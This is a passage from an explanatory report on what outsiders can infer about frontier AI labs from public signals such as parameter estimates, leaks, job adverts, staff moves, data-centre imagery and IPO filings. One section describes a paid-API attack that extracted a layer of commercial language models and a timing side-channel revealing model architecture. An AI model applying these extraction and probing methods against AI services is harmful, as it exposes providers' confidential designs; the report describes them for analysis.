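| GPT-4o | 200 billion | 139 billion | 720 billion | |
| GPT-5.4 | | 163 billion | | 1.1 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | | 866 billion | 5.3 trillion | 1.6 trillion |
| GPT-5.5 | | | 9.7 trillion | 4.7 trillion |

The comparison is slightly unfair to Nikolić because it uses his raw results, which he halves before treating them as a minimum. Even so, the estimates for GPT-5.4 differ nearly sevenfold, and the true sizes aren't public, so nobody can say which method came closest. Rankings within one company's range are probably more reliable. Nikolić's minimums put Anthropic's Opus above Sonnet and Sonnet above Haiku, which matches the order in Anthropic's advertising.

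### What the public interface exposes

Outsiders have worked out some facts about models' designs exactly. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed that a customer with ordinary paid access could recover one layer of certain commercial models. For less than $20, they extracted the whole layer from two older OpenAI models and learned how many numbers each model used internally to represent a token (1,024 and 2,048). They also found this number for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a more important model. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. Nikolić (2026) describes the typical interface as one that returns text but not the probabilities behind it. A rival can learn very little from one layer about how a lab trained its model, but a lab can expose a design detail this way without deciding to publish it.

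Labs can't hide response times so easily. In a transformer with full attention, the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling a prompt's length roughly quadruples that part of the work. Epoch AI had noticed that OpenAI doubled its input price for prompts above 272,000 tokens, while Anthropic charged the same rate at any length. In late 2026 it timed how long two OpenAI models and two Anthropic models took to start replying to prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens.

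The timings matched the prices. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, another 10,000 tokens added 0.07 seconds to a prompt of 100,000 tokens but 0.22 seconds to a prompt of a million. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, they added 0.13 seconds at both lengths. Epoch AI concluded that the companies had made very different design choices, and that Anthropic relied much less on full attention. Epoch AI needed between 30 and 112 requests per model to reach this conclusion.

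The evidence is good for Sonnet but inconclusive for the larger Claude Opus 5, whose response times were too erratic. Network delays and queues for chips also affect the timings. Several designs would produce the same straight line, including some that open-weight developers already use, so a rival would learn the general direction of Anthropic's work but not the particular technique. Repeated measurements can also reveal changes in a lab's approach. When Epoch AI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, the part of the delay that grows with the square of the prompt's length was 59% smaller than in GPT-6 Sol, which suggests that OpenAI had changed the model's design or the software that runs it.

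### The Mythos and Claude Code exposures

In March 2026 Anthropic twice published internal material by accident. The first time, the system that ran its website made every uploaded file public unless somebody marked it private. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026) reported that close to 3,000 unpublished files were available to anyone who knew how to request them from the system. Anthropic closed off access on 26 March, after *Fortune* told it about the problem, and blamed human error.

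Many of the files were discarded images and logos, but one was a draft announcement of a model called Claude Mythos. According to Nolan's *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (2026), the draft described a fully trained model in a new tier, larger and more capable than Opus, but expensive to run and not yet ready for general release. Anthropic planned to give it first to organisations that could use it to strengthen their software against attack. The company then confirmed that it was testing the model with early customers.

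Outsiders therefore learned a large part of Anthropic's capability timeline in one evening. They learned much less about its methods, beyond the fact that Anthropic still thought a larger model was worth building. Anyone who inferred from the end of training that a general release was close would have been wrong, because in June Anthropic was still limiting Mythos to partners.

The second exposure revealed more about engineering. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) describes how the security researcher Chaofan Shou found the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in a public software registry on 31 March. Companies normally scramble such code before they release it, but Anthropic had included a source map, a file that lets a developer recover the original. Anthropic removed the package promptly, but people had already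 copied the code more than 40,000 times, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Inside Claude Code*. Anthropic could do little about those copies, whereas closing the website's file store had stopped further access after the first exposure.

The code was about 500,000 lines long and included no model weights. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* that it was the "harness", the software that tells the model how to use other tools and keeps it within limits. Some of Claude Code's ability comes from the harness rather than the model, so competitors could study the harness to improve their own products. Readers of the code also found signs of unreleased features and further evidence of the coming model. According to the security site BeyondMachines, they also found an "Undercover Mode", meant to stop the AI from revealing internal codenames when Anthropic's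 staff used it on public projects.

Both mistakes arose in routine support work, which the 1990 OPSEC monograph identifies as the likely source of the most accessible indicators. Similar mistakes had happened before. An early version of Claude Code exposed its source code in February 2025, and Apple revealed the names of new iPhones in 2018 through a file on its own website. Outsiders can also expose a lab's secrets. AI Frontiers reports that in July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Nolan adds that AI coding tools can now search public files for this sort of material automatically, so a lab should expect someone to find its next mistake sooner.

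### Timelines that labs announce themselves

Labs disclose some of their plans deliberately. In October 2025 OpenAI publicly set goals of building an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026 it announced in a post, *Research acceleration*, that it had met the first goal and was still aiming for the second.

A rival or a government could learn much of what it would want to know about OpenAI's expectations from these dates. But they are hard to interpret because "research intern" has no agreed definition and OpenAI was judging its own success. Like Amodei's forecasts, the goals may also be optimistic for commercial reasons, and they reveal almost nothing about methods.

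Labs sometimes also disclose results from unreleased systems. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it had already announced that another of its models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. That model was still months from release, according to AI Frontiers. Without the announcement, an observer who judged OpenAI only by its products would have underestimated it.

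Figures on how a lab's staff work may reveal more about its pace than its goals do. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month. At that rate it would grow about four-thousandfold in a year, so the trend can't continue for long. Greater use of agents doesn't prove that research is speeding up by the same amount, since researchers may be handing over easier tasks or letting the agents run for longer.

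## What do job postings, staff moves and staff talk reveal?

A lab can spend months reviewing a paper or a system card before releasing it. What hiring reveals is harder to control, because the lab has to tell strangers what the work involves to get them to apply. The people it hires write their own professional profiles, move to competitors, and talk to friends, journalists and podcast hosts.

### Reading a job advert

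For Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, analysed the roles that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind were advertising in early March. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, did the same in June for six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, ByteDance and Alibaba. Both relied on a handful of details that an applicant might skim past:

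| Part of the advert | Example | Reasonable inference | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job title | "Camera ISP Software Engineer" at OpenAI (an ISP is a chip that processes images) | OpenAI is building something with a camera | What the thing is |
| Required skill | One ByteDance role needs Nvidia's CUDA software, while another favours people who know the Chinese Ascend and Cambricon chips | ByteDance runs its models on Nvidia chips and is looking into alternatives | How much it uses each |
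| Location | A DeepSeek data-centre job in Inner Mongolia | DeepSeek has or plans a data centre there | Its size and its chips |
| Team name | "Universes" at Anthropic | Anthropic trains models on long tasks in realistic simulated settings | How it builds the settings, and how well they work |
| Number of openings | 21 chip roles at OpenAI | The company's chip programme is a serious one | How many people it will really hire |

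The team names come closest to revealing an algorithmic insight. Besides Universes, Anthropic had an Environment Scaling team, which builds the practice tasks that models attempt during reinforcement learning. OpenAI was hiring for its Synthetic RL team, which works on simulators, artificial feedback and self-play, where a model trains against itself. A rival could conclude that both labs expected a lot from better practice tasks and might move some of its own researchers to work on them, but it would still have to figure out how to build them.

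The number of adverts is only a rough guide to a team's size or growth. The 21 chip roles made up 3% of OpenAI's list, which implies about 700 openings. Denain and Hutcheson warn that a single listing might produce ten hires or none. A team with twenty openings could be large and growing, or it might not exist yet. Some adverts are only for replacing people who have left. In *Are Online Job Postings Informative to Investors?*, Gutiérrez, Lourie and colleagues (2019) found that companies that advertised more jobs tended to perform better afterwards, and that the link was stronger when the adverts probably reflected growth rather than replacement. Share prices also rose when the number of adverts did, so investors seem to treat the count as new information.

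Outsiders can use company accounts to check what they infer from job adverts about commercial strategy, but they can't check inferences about training methods this way. Wu and colleagues found that the Chinese start-up MiniMax was hiring in San Francisco, London, Dubai, Tokyo and several other foreign cities, and that it earned 73% of its 2025 revenue abroad. Its competitor Z.ai, whose hiring was less international, earned 9.8% abroad.

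### Did the adverts point the right way?

OpenAI's consumer device is a fairly good test of what job postings reveal. In March the company had 15 openings for the project. One advert sought a camera engineer to work on a portable, battery-powered device, another sought a researcher to get transformer models running on the device itself, and a third, for an operating-systems engineer, mentioned custom chips. Denain and Hutcheson concluded that OpenAI was probably making a portable device with a camera and its own AI chip.

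In July, *OpenAI's first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the device was a smart speaker with a camera, a battery and parts that move by themselves. If that report is correct, the analysts were right about the camera and the battery, but they couldn't have told from these roles that the device was a speaker. The camera had also been reported before their analysis, and adverts are much easier to interpret for someone who already has a good idea of the answer. In February, a month before the analysis, MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026) relayed a report from The Information and gave a planned launch date of early 2027.

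OpenAI's job adverts also revealed its return to robotics, but only vaguely. The company had disbanded its robotics team by 2021, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Revives OpenAI’s Robotics Ambitions in Hiring Push*. In early 2025 VentureBeat reported adverts for robotics hardware engineers who would explore "a broad range of robotic form factors". A more direct clue had again come first, when Caitlin Kalinowski announced about two months earlier that she was joining OpenAI to lead robotics and consumer hardware.

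Later adverts mentioned simulation and teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot remotely. The Decoder's *OpenAI is quietly rebuilding its robotics team* cited these adverts and the hiring of Chengshu Li, a Stanford researcher who had worked on tests for humanoid household robots, to suggest that OpenAI might be building humanoids too. OpenAI had not confirmed this. The company later recruited openly for robotics, which bore out the adverts' general signal, but general-purpose robots need not be humanoid.

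DeepSeek's job adverts indicated a move into AI agents months before it had a product. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek’s Latest Job Postings Highlight Pivot to Agentic AI* (2026) counted 17 openings in March, with titles such as "Agent Infrastructure Engineer". That summer The Strategist, published by an Australian security think tank, found that most of DeepSeek's vacancies were for engineers who could build software for agents, and that some pointed to an agent with cybersecurity capabilities. DeepSeek still hadn't released any agent by then, so the March adverts were not a sign of an imminent launch.

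A lack of job adverts can mislead as well. In March Denain and Hutcheson found no chip-design roles at Anthropic and described it as not developing its own chips. In April Reuters reported that Anthropic was exploring designing its own, in a story NDTV carried as *Anthropic Exploring Possibility Of Designing Its Own AI chips*. Three people with direct knowledge of the project then told The Information that early work had begun and that Anthropic had talked to Samsung about manufacturing, Liu reports in *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*. Anthropic also hired Clive Chan, who had helped to build OpenAI's chip programme.

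Outsiders learned of Anthropic's chip plan from people who talked, before the job advert appeared. The Next Web's *Anthropic confirmed it is designing custom chips for Claude* describes a listing for engineers who had "shipped silicon", which the company confirmed was for a new in-house team. The March description may well have been accurate, since The Next Web says that no dedicated team existed even in April. But a company can spend months deciding whether to start a project, and talking to suppliers about it, before it needs to recruit anyone. Rivals can learn little from adverts about that stage, which is when they would most like to know.

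### Do companies thin out their adverts?

Accounting researchers have studied whether companies leave information out of job adverts to keep it from competitors. Companies seem to do this, but only a little.

*Disclosing Labor Demand* (Sran, 2022) used just under three million adverts that American manufacturers posted between 2014 and 2017. It compared adverts for the same job that asked for the same number of specialised skills and the same degree and experience. The shorter of two such adverts probably contains less about why the company wants this person and what they will do. Privately held companies, which generally disclose less about themselves, wrote adverts about 3% shorter than those of listed companies. The average advert for an engineer, manager or similar employee was 554 words long, so the difference is about 17 words. Listed companies that had permission to redact parts of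 their financial filings also wrote shorter adverts.

Some companies hide their names instead. In industries that rely heavily on trade secrets, adverts were about four percentage points more likely to omit the employer's name, a large difference given that only about 5% of adverts for such jobs were anonymous in the first place. Omitting the name might not help a frontier lab much, since few employers need someone to train a model on tens of thousands of chips.

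These comparisons can't rule out other differences between secretive companies and the rest. Sran therefore also looked at what happened after May 2016, when a new federal law, the Defend Trade Secrets Act, made it easier to sue over stolen trade secrets. A company benefits most from this protection if it hasn't published the secret itself. After the law passed, adverts for innovative jobs became 2.5% to 3% shorter, relative to adverts for jobs such as sales and production. They also asked for about 6% more specialised skills. Companies were apparently starting more innovative projects and writing less about them. The version published in *The Accounting Review*, Sran (2025), reports the same pattern.

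The companies cut the surrounding explanation but kept the list of skills, presumably because they couldn't find the right applicants without it. An outsider could still learn a lot from that list, as the ByteDance example suggests. They also cut less from postings for jobs that usually took a long time to fill.

Competition can make job adverts more specific. In *Technological peer pressure and skill specificity of job postings*, Cao, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found that companies under strong technological competition gave more detail about the skills they wanted in technical staff. These companies listed 27 more specific skills on average, according to George Mason University's *In Silicon Valley, human capital trumps intellectual capital* (2024). That figure is probably the total across a company's adverts, because the researchers added up their scores by company and year. The university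 gives the example of a company that wants someone "to build machine learning tools". A more specific advert would name the algorithm, random forests, and the purpose, predicting which credit-card customers will default. It would attract better applicants, but competitors would also learn what the company was working on.

Cao and colleagues also found that the effect was weaker in companies that relied on trade secrets and stronger in those that made only incremental improvements. According to George Mason, the researchers' guess is that companies working on breakthroughs have too much to lose. More detailed adverts seem to go with better hiring. *Matchmaking or Information Leakage?*, a study of more than eight million adverts by listed companies, found that more specific adverts predicted higher employee satisfaction and productivity, though well-run companies may just write better adverts.

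These findings lead to opposite predictions for AI labs. Their dependence on trade secrets should make their job adverts vague, but their fierce competition for a small number of people should make the adverts specific. Neither Sran nor Cao studied frontier labs, and their measures can miss the detail that reveals a secret. A lab could shorten an advert by 3% and leave in the word "camera", or remove that one word and barely change the length.

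### Staff moves

When someone changes jobs, outsiders may learn what the new employer is planning. For example, Anthropic had no chip team when it hired Chan, who had helped to build one elsewhere, so even readers who knew nothing about chip design could guess that it planned to start one.

Most staff moves get no press coverage, but they appear on professional networking sites. A typical profile lists an employer, job title, dates and skills, and sometimes a team name. A lab can edit its own job adverts, but its employees write their profiles to impress their next employer, so they have a reason to mention the skills that the lab would prefer to leave out. Someone who collects hundreds of profiles can estimate a team's size, which specialities it has added and which companies its members came from. These estimates will be biased, because profiles go out of date, people inflate their titles,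 and those doing the most sensitive work may be the most careful about what they post.

Departures are harder to interpret than arrivals. Fortune (2026) reported in February that six of xAI's twelve founders had left, five within a year. They included Tony Wu, who had led the reasoning team, and Kyle Kosic, who had overseen infrastructure before moving to OpenAI in 2024. According to The Next Web (2026), Jimmy Ba resigned within a day of Wu's announcement, reportedly amid tension over demands for better models. By late March more founders had left, and xAI's chief, Elon Musk, said the company was being "rebuilt from the foundations up".

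The departures were therefore an early sign of upheaval. But one founder, Igor Babuschkin, left to start a venture capital firm, and people also leave successful companies to do that. Two resignations within a day may have had the same cause, in which case an analyst should count them as little more than one sign. The departures revealed nothing publicly about xAI's training methods.

A competitor that hires a lab's staff may learn more than the public does, because recruits bring knowledge that was never in a document, including knowledge of what failed. Suppose there are ten equally promising ways to fix a problem, only one works, and each takes a month to test. A team that starts from nothing will need five and a half months on average. If a new recruit knows that six of the ten fail, the average drops to two and a half. The recruit may save the team those three months without revealing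 the old employer's method, for example by showing little enthusiasm for the six in a planning meeting.

Trade-secret law forbids the recruit to pass on confidential information, but the recruit will still remember what didn't work, and the old employer would have trouble detecting help based on that knowledge. Fortune's account gives no sign that Kosic took anything confidential to OpenAI, but OpenAI could still benefit from Kosic's experience.

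American labs are unusually exposed to this. Wu and colleagues found that these labs asked applicants for technical jobs to have 5.5 years of experience on average, compared with 1.6 years at Chinese companies, which recruit more students and recent graduates. Many people with 5.5 years of experience will have gained some of it at a competitor. About 85% of the leading American labs' openings were in San Francisco, so staff can often change employers without moving house. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner worried about a more extreme case in which a Chinese lab offers $100 million to someone who knows all the important secrets. He thought in 2024 that thousands of people across the labs had access to the most important ones.

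### Staff talk

Some employees reveal things on purpose. The Decoder (2026) reported that when Ba left xAI in February 2026, he predicted in his farewell post that AI systems would begin improving themselves in repeated loops within twelve months. This is a hint about capability timelines from someone who had seen a frontier lab's unreleased work, but it is very hard to use. Ba didn't make clear whether he meant xAI, another lab or the whole field, and there is no agreed test for when such a loop has started. People will probably still disagree about whether he was right when the twelve months end in February 2027.

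In other cases an employee says something without intending to reveal anything, and the lab objects. In February 2025 Benjamin De Kraker, an engineer at xAI, posted his ranking of AI models for coding. He put the company's unreleased model, Grok 3, below several OpenAI models and above Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and marked it "expected, tbd". xAI told him to delete the post or lose his job, and he left. Windows Central quotes him as saying that xAI considered even the mention of Grok 3 confidential.

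Musk had announced Grok 3 on the same platform more than a month earlier, as Futurism's *Poster's Paradise* points out, so its existence was no secret. De Kraker's ranking could only have revealed that someone inside the company expected the model to be good but not the best. He said that this was his opinion and that he didn't know where the model would end up. But an outsider couldn't easily have told whether he was guessing or had seen test results, which may be why xAI cared. Its objection also brought the ranking to the attention of many people who would otherwise never have seen it.

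Long interviews carry a different risk, because the speaker has to keep finding things to talk about. In January 2026 another xAI engineer, Sulaiman Ghori, spent 71 minutes on the podcast *Relentless* describing life inside the company, where he had worked for less than a year. IBTimes UK reported that he had left by the following week, under the headline *The 71-Minute Podcast that Cost an xAI Engineer his Job*. The timing suggests a link but doesn't prove that xAI dismissed him for what he said, or that what he said was a secret.

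Private conversation is probably more dangerous than job postings or staff moves, though it leaves little evidence. People from competing labs may well meet at the San Francisco parties that Aschenbrenner complained about, and conferences give them a professional reason to be open. A researcher who presents a paper will get questions about what the team tried next, and may answer more freely after the talk than a publication reviewer would have liked.

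Elicitation exploits this openness by drawing information out of someone through apparently ordinary conversation, for example by stating something slightly wrong and letting the expert correct it. A recruiter, an investor or a fellow researcher has an innocent reason to ask what someone is working on, so the person answering may never realise that the conversation had another purpose. What they revealed may not seem important to them either. A remark such as "we gave up on that months ago" describes no technique, but it can save a competitor from trying the same thing.

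Staff talk was among the main worries of the experts RAND consulted in May 2025. They thought casual conversations, conference presentations and social events posed major risks that technical controls alone could not address. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues started from an earlier list of ways to steal model weights and added six that applied particularly to insights, including elicitation and the use of former employees as sources. The experts considered former employees a feasible source even for the weakest class of attacker, roughly one person with a few days and up to $1,000.

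For these ratings, the experts judged whether each method was feasible, yes or no, and RAND combined their answers into a score from one to five. A high score means that many of them thought a method could work, but it doesn't measure how often people use the method or how much they learn from it. Experience may also have affected which threats the experts stressed, since most people in the industry can probably remember an indiscreet conversation but few have seen a foreign intelligence service at work.

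### Prediction markets

An employee can also reveal a secret by betting on it in a prediction market, where people buy contracts that pay out if something happens, such as a lab releasing a model by a certain date. If the contract pays $1, its price is roughly the probability that traders give to the event. Someone who knows the release date can buy the contract cheaply, but a large purchase raises the price, which everyone can see.

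If the price jumps from 20 cents to 60 cents, the odds go from 1:4 to 3:2, so traders have treated the purchase as evidence with a likelihood ratio of six. That is twice the ratio of any indicator in the earlier invented example. Alchian reasoned from a share price in much the same way.

The inference can easily be wrong, because in a market with few traders one overconfident outsider can move the price as far as an insider can. Prediction markets also reveal timelines better than methods, because a contract needs an outcome that everyone can check. A release date meets that requirement, but a training technique may never become public.

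### Hype, jokes and marketing

Most of what lab employees post about their work is poor evidence. Many of them own shares in the company, want to attract recruits, or enjoy the attention they get from hinting at a breakthrough. Others are joking, and the tone is lost when someone shares the post as a screenshot.

A vague hint is weak evidence of a breakthrough because it would probably have appeared anyway. Suppose staff at a lab post excited hints in 80% of the months when they have made a breakthrough and in 60% of the months when they haven't. The likelihood ratio is only 1.33, so a hint should raise an analyst's estimate of the chance of a breakthrough from 10% to about 13%.

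A job advert is usually better evidence than a boastful post because a misleading advert creates work for the lab. A lab that advertised for camera engineers just to confuse its competitors would have to deal with hundreds of applicants. A misleading post has no consequences for its author unless it is specific enough for people to notice later that it was wrong. De Kraker's ranking was specific enough for readers to compare with the model once they could use it, whereas "Big things coming" is too vague to be proved wrong.

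Hints also seem more accurate in hindsight than they were. After a major release, people recall the cryptic post that seems to have predicted it and forget the dozens that led to nothing. To judge whether an employee's hints are worth following, an observer has to record them before the outcome is known and count the misses.

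## What do chip purchases, data centres and financial filings reveal?

In the early 1950s the economists at RAND wanted to know which metal went into the new hydrogen bomb. One of them, Armen Alchian, suspected lithium, beryllium, thorium or thallium. He asked Herman Kahn, a colleague who might have known, but Kahn said he couldn't tell him. Alchian then spent about ten minutes looking up each metal's producers in a government yearbook, and asked a stockbroker for their share prices. Only the Lithium Corporation of America's had risen sharply. He circulated a memo, and within days RAND's management made him withdraw it.

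Alchian was right. On 1 March 1954, in a test called Castle Bravo, the United States exploded its first bomb fuelled by lithium deuteride, a solid compound of lithium and heavy hydrogen. His memo is lost, but Newhard (2014), in *The stock market speaks*, repeated the analysis with daily prices from 1953 and 1954:

| Company (metal) | March 1954 | Whole of 1954 |
|---|---|---|
| Lithium Corporation (lithium) | +28.2% | +461% |
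| Beryllium Corporation (beryllium) | −5.4% | +64% |
| American Smelting (thallium) | +14.7% | +61% |
| Metal Hydrides (thorium) | +19.6% | +62% |
| Dow Jones index | +2.3% | +43% |

Alchian's memories, which he recorded about half a century later, don't match the share prices. In one account he said the price rose from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December. He said he wrote the memo in January and the test followed in February. Newhard found that the shares ended 1953 at $5.13, stood at $8.88 just before the test, and first passed $13 on 23 March, three weeks after the test. Alchian probably wrote the memo after the test if he remembered the price correctly, but was working from a much smaller rise if he remembered the months correctly.

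On 28 January 1954 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that lithium was "the key in making a new top-secret hydrogen bomb", so some investors may have been reacting to that report. Demand for lithium in grease and ceramics was also growing, but Newhard argues, probably rightly, that ordinary business news can't explain so large a jump in the share price. Alchian also started with only four candidates, so he needed much less evidence than someone who had no idea what to look for.

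Newhard's method works best on small, specialised companies. He left out Westinghouse, Monsanto and DuPont because they were too big and diversified for one metal to affect their share prices. An AI lab's suppliers also include both large, diversified companies and small, specialised ones. The lab's business may hardly matter to a giant such as Google, but it can transform a smaller company, whose investors will want to know where the money is coming from.

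### Measuring a data centre from outside

A lab can limit knowledge of a formula to a few people, but it needs large buildings full of chips to use it. In November 2025 Epoch AI (2025) launched a free database of large AI data centres and published the satellite images it had commissioned. TechSpot reported that one entry listed Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio at about 691 megawatts and $18 billion. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, by 3 December 2026 the database covered about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%.

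The analysts first have to find a site. A news report may name only a county, so they search satellite images for freshly cleared land and unusual buildings. They identified one Amazon site in Mississippi because it looked like an Amazon data centre they already knew in Indiana. Unlike warehouses, AI data centres have rows of cooling units with fans, a line of backup generators and an electrical substation.

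Local permits add details that the images can't show. Diesel generators pollute the air, so an American data centre normally needs a permit for them, and the documents give their number and power. Some also include blueprints and the number of buildings planned. A lab can't skip this paperwork to keep its plans secret, because the permits exist to protect the neighbours. Safety requirements also made nuclear tests harder to keep secret. As Newhard recounts, the *Wall Street Journal* noticed in 1958 that one government agency was keeping the timing of the Pacific tests secret while another broadcast uncoded warnings telling pilots when to stay away.

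Cooling equipment is a good guide to a building's power use because almost all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to model cooling capacity from features such as the number and size of the fans. On one Google building in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed a cooling water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

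Epoch AI's analysts misidentified the type of cooling on a Microsoft building in Wisconsin and estimated its power at 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for its size. Overall, Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of the power available to computing equipment to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

Epoch AI had six estimates of the total power per building at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. Some came from direct reports and others from its own models of cooling and chips. The estimates may not be fully independent, since Epoch AI tuned its cooling model using sites it already knew something about.

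Satellite images don't show which chips a data centre contains. When no better source exists, Epoch AI infers this from its estimates of which companies own which chips, and assumes that a chip goes into service about three months after its sale. For example, a data centre that Google opened in early 2026 probably contains the two latest generations of Google's own chips.

Rivals who watch data centre construction can also often see that a lab will have much more computing power a year or more before the lab trains anything with it. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) puts the time from the start of building to operation at between just over one year and about 3.6 years.

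Specialists still disagree about individual sites. *Data Centers 2026*, by Data Center Richness, points out that Epoch AI ranks Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, first in the race to a gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranks it fourth. SemiAnalysis sells its model to companies instead of publishing it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, so outsiders can't easily find out why the rankings differ.

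### Estimating a training run

An analyst who knows how much power a site has can estimate how much computing a lab could do there:

training compute = (facility power ÷ power per chip) × operations per second per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of its theoretical speed that a chip achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. The power per chip has to include the chip's share of the power used by servers, networking and cooling.

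Suppose a lab used one Abilene building for a single training run lasting 90 days, and the building held Nvidia B200 chips:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Power left after cooling and other losses | 147 MW ÷ 1.4 | 105 MW |
| Power per chip, with its share of servers and network | 1.2 kW × 1.74 | 2.09 kW |
| Number of chips | 105 MW ÷ 2.09 kW | about 50,000 |
| Theoretical speed | 50,000 × 5 × 10¹⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations a second |
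| Speed at 40% utilisation | 2.5 × 10²⁰ × 0.4 | 10²⁰ operations a second |
| Total over 90 days | 10²⁰ × 7.8 million seconds | 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations |

The ratios of 1.4 and 1.74 are the ones Epoch AI uses. The chip's power and speed come from Nvidia's specifications for its GB200 servers. The speed is for calculations with 8-bit numbers, which Epoch AI believes are standard for frontier training. The utilisation and the 90 days are guesses, because there is little evidence of either outside the lab.

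Errors in the inputs multiply. If the power, chip speed, utilisation and time are each wrong by a factor of 1.4 in the same direction, the estimate will be wrong by a factor of 1.4⁴, or about 3.8. Independent errors partly cancel, so a factor of about two is more typical. Mistaking the type of chip would add to the error, because the same building could run about 86,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, but their combined speed would be about a third lower.

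The calculation also assumes that the lab used the whole building for one training run. If half the chips were serving customers, the total would halve, and satellite images could not show the difference. The lab could also have linked the building to others. The result is therefore more useful as a limit on what a lab could have trained at a known site by a certain date than as an estimate of what it did train.

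Outsiders can sometimes work out an unpublished detail from published figures. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) takes the terms of Anthropic's computing contract with SpaceX from SpaceX's share prospectus. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for more than 220,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips most labs use) and more than 300 megawatts of power. That is about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, too little for a data centre full of B200s, so most of the chips are probably from the H100 generation. The per-chip figure is approximate because the chip count and the power are both given as minimums.

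The rent is nearly $8 per chip-hour, compared with the $3 Erdil assumed when he estimated GPT-4o's size in 2024. Either computing power had become much scarcer or the contract covers more than those chips.

### What share sales force a lab to disclose

Anthropic had to publish far more about itself before it could sell shares to the public. It delayed this disclosure by a few months by submitting a confidential draft registration in June 2026. According to *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), the regulator's public database on 6 September still held no filing for the share sale. Anthropic published the registration statement in October and raised $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

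The October version had no full results for the third quarter, and some commentators suspected Anthropic of hiding them. Mowshowitz thought it couldn't have prepared accounts to the required standard in 26 days. He expected the next amendment to include them, and it did a week later. In the meantime, observers relied on Bloomberg's figures of $16.8 billion in revenue and an "adjusted" operating margin of 11%. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the official revenue as $17.0 billion, so Bloomberg's revenue figure was almost right. But Anthropic had made an operating loss, which observers would not have guessed from the adjusted margin.

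Anthropic's spending commitments are more useful to a rival than its past results. The same amendment put them at $895.4 billion, and a further one on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion, mostly for computing. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026 and expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, with nearly all the rest falling between 2031 and 2045. Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026) reports that Anthropic owes at least $121.3 billion of the total to Google, $110.0 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity.

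These commitments are evidence about Anthropic's private forecasts. The next year's payments slightly exceed a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Amodei said in December 2025 that the company plans for an outcome near the bottom tenth of its forecasts, so that it can still pay if growth disappoints. If it has done so, even its pessimistic forecast must include a lot of growth. The commitments are stronger evidence than an executive's optimistic speech, because the company will have to pay even if it is wrong. But Anthropic also has plenty of investors' money to spend, and it could expect more customers without expecting a breakthrough.

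*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives further details from the October statement. Computing cost Anthropic $5.6 billion in the second quarter, almost half its revenue. The company uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and plans to lease data centres that partners will build and manage for it. A competitor could have guessed some of this from job adverts, but not the amounts.

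### What Anthropic blacked out

Anthropic also had to publish its important contracts, but American securities rules let a company omit details that it treats as private or confidential if they are not material, meaning important to investors. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found large sections of the commercial agreements blacked out. Readers can see that the chip company Broadcom will finance up to $42 billion of chip rent at 9% interest, but not the revenue targets that trigger Google's funding, the units of capacity that trigger Amazon's, or the price of each "pod" of chips.

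Anthropic thus disclosed the dollar amounts but hid much of what a reader would need to convert them into chips. Its commitment to Google averages about $16.5 billion a year, which would rent about a third of a gigawatt at the price in the SpaceX contract. But Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of computing capacity costs $38 billion to build and equip. If that cost is spread over five years, with nothing added for electricity or Google's profit, the same payments would cover more than two gigawatts. A rival who had only the dollar figure could be wrong about the capacity by a factor of six.

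### When suppliers disclose a lab's contracts

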